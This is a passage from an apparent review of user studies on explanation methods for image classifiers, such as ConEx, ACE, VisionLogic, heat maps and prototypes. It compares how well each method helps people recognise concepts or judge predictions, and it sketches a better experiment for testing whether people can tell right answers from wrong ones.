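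Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx with a task that had a right answer. Fifty-eight participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to find the matching concept among five from the same class, each illustrated with typical examples. They chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, compared with 20% for guessing. ConEx's lead over both other methods was highly significant.

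This task tests whether a concept looks consistent enough for people to recognise it again. A person can match one picture of a wheel with other wheels without learning anything about the classifier. The task also favours ConEx, because its examples are pieces that an AI model selected to fit a phrase such as "yellow beak". ACE and MCD find their concepts in the network's embeddings, where a real pattern may have no simple description. A method could therefore do well by showing people easily recognised categories that the network hardly uses.

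### Support for each kind, by task

The best evidence that an explanation helps people predict a model's output is for VisionLogic's boxes on images of huskies and wolves. The method's developers tested only one biased classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable. The results for ACE and CRAFT show that this support does not extend to concept explanations in general.

There is good evidence that people like named concepts and can discuss them, but the concepts were little better than example images at helping people identify a model's prediction. They do let a person correct a bottleneck model, which can improve its predictions, although most of the evidence for this comes from simulated users.

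Some evidence suggests that heat maps help people interpret an extracted concept. But in the TCAV caption experiment, where heat maps were used to explain a whole prediction, readers did little better than guessing. FunnyBirds tests whether heat maps match the network, so a good score there does not mean that people will read them correctly.

With example images, people worked quickly and were only slightly less accurate than with concepts. Example images are the closest to prototypes of the explanations in these performance studies, but a prototype network also marks the matching patches and gives a similarity score for each. Panigrahi and colleagues included prototypes as mock-ups, but their published comparisons don't separate prototypes from the other two kinds of explanation.

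None of the studies of concept counts, VisionLogic, FaCT, ConEx or the mock-ups asked people to decide whether a prediction was correct. The fox test comes closest, and none of the explanations in it worked better than giving no explanation. A direct test would show different groups the same photographs with one classifier's answers, some right and some wrong. Each group would get heat maps, named concepts, prototypes or no explanation, and would decide which answers to accept. The test would have to count correct answers rejected as well as errors caught, because people who rejected every answer would catch every error.
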